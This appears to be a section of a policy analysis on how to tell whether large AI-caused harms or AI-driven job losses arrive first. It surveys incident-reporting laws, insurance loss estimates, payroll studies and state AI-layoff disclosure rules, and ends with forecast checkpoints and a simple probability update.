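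Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require such reports within 72 hours.

These reports should help date an event, but they won't settle most cases. The reporting duties don't cover specialised software, and a frontier developer may never learn that a criminal gang has used its open model. California keeps individual reports confidential and plans to publish only anonymised summaries, so the panel would often need the developer's permission to see the details.

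Insurers and the firms that advise them can estimate costs quickly. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, which the insurance industry set up, published its £1.9 billion estimate for the Jaguar Land Rover attack within two months. But insurance payouts are a poor measure of total damage. Jaguar Land Rover reportedly had no cyber insurance, and the insurer Parametrix expected policies to cover only 10–20% of large American companies' losses from the CrowdStrike outage. The panel should therefore use estimates of the whole loss, including lost business.

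### Records of job losses

Payroll records are the best source for measuring labour-market disruption because they cover millions of workers and show whom firms stopped hiring. The method still has to be fixed in advance, so that a forecaster can't choose between defensible methods afterwards. The Stanford economists first reported a 13% decline in employment for young workers in AI-exposed jobs in July 2025, after adjusting for shocks to individual firms. The simpler comparison they now prefer gives 15% for the same month.

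California's tracker of unemployment claims measures layoffs rather than hiring. Padilla's *California launches tool to track whether AI is costing workers jobs* reports that when the state launched the tracker in June 2026, the first results showed no statewide rise in claims from occupations highly exposed to AI.

Several governments also want employers to say when AI is behind a layoff.

| Place | Status in December 2026 | Results so far |
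|---|---|---|
| New York | A box on layoff notices since March 2025 | Almost no employer has ticked it |
| Connecticut | In force since October 2026 | Too early |
| California | Signed in September 2026, starts in July 2027 | None yet |
| United States | Bill before Congress | None |

More than 160 companies filed layoff notices in the first year of New York's AI disclosure rule, and none blamed AI or automation, the National Law Review found. By late May, one company had. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, thinks the rule needs clearer guidance and that until then "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). A bill introduced in January would write the disclosure requirement into the state's layoff law (New York State Senate, 2026).

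California's new law requires much more detail. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), if AI or other automation caused a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must list the number of jobs, the occupations, the tasks it will automate and the type of system. The state will publish a summary every quarter.

The law still has large gaps. It applies to sites that have employed at least 75 people in the past year, and a mass layoff means at least 50 people within 30 days. An employer that dismissed 40 people every other month would lay off 240 a year without reaching that threshold. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows that an earlier draft also made employers report when AI led them to stop hiring for a position, but legislators removed that duty. The removal matters because most of AI's apparent effect so far has come through hiring. The state must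 instead report on hiring by 1 January 2028. Penalties remain at most $500 for each day of a violation, according to the law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

Two U.S. senators introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* in November 2025, and House members followed with their own version in June. The bill would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts it among six bills on AI and work in the year to mid-March 2026.

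Voluntary announcements give a very different picture from New York's notices. Employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts from January to November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, whose figures Giella reported. Those cuts were 21% of all the cuts the firm counted, but less than 1% of the roughly 19 million layoffs and dismissals American employers make in eleven months. Employers have reasons both to exaggerate AI's role and to hide it, so neither count should decide the question.

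### What should change people's minds

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) are sceptical that AI has hurt entry-level jobs so far, but still recommend closely monitoring a set of variables. The observations below are a similar set for determining whether large real-world harm or labour-market disruption comes first. Their sizes are judgements, chosen to be clearly different from today's figures.

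| View | What should weaken it | Check in |
|---|---|---|
| Harm first | AI carries out part of at least 400 reported attacks in a year, but none of them costs over $100 million | January 2029 |
| Harm first | A major occupation falls 20% short because of AI, and no harm event has happened | January 2030 |
| Jobs first | The gap for young workers in exposed jobs shrinks below 10% | June 2028 |
| Jobs first | No major occupation is even 10% short because of AI | January 2029 |
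| Both slow | The young workers' gap passes 30%, and a gap of 10% opens among workers in their thirties | June 2028 |
| Both slow | AI causes two events that each cost over $1 billion within twelve months | January 2029 |

Four hundred attacks would be about five times the number recorded in 2026 up to mid-November. If attacks increased that much without doing serious damage, it would be hard to argue that more attempts soon lead to a disaster. A 30% gap for young workers is slightly above the current trend, which would reach about 28% by June 2028. A gap among people in their thirties would matter even more, because experience has protected older workers so far.

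A year without a large AI harm event should change people's views less than a year with one. Suppose someone thinks the annual chance of an AI harm event of $1 billion is equally likely to be 30% or 5%. After two years without an event, they should put the probability of the higher rate at 35%, and after five years at 18%. If an event happened in the first year, they should raise it to 86%. People who expect harm first could therefore reasonably keep their view through 2028 if nothing happens, but should be much less confident by the end of 2031.
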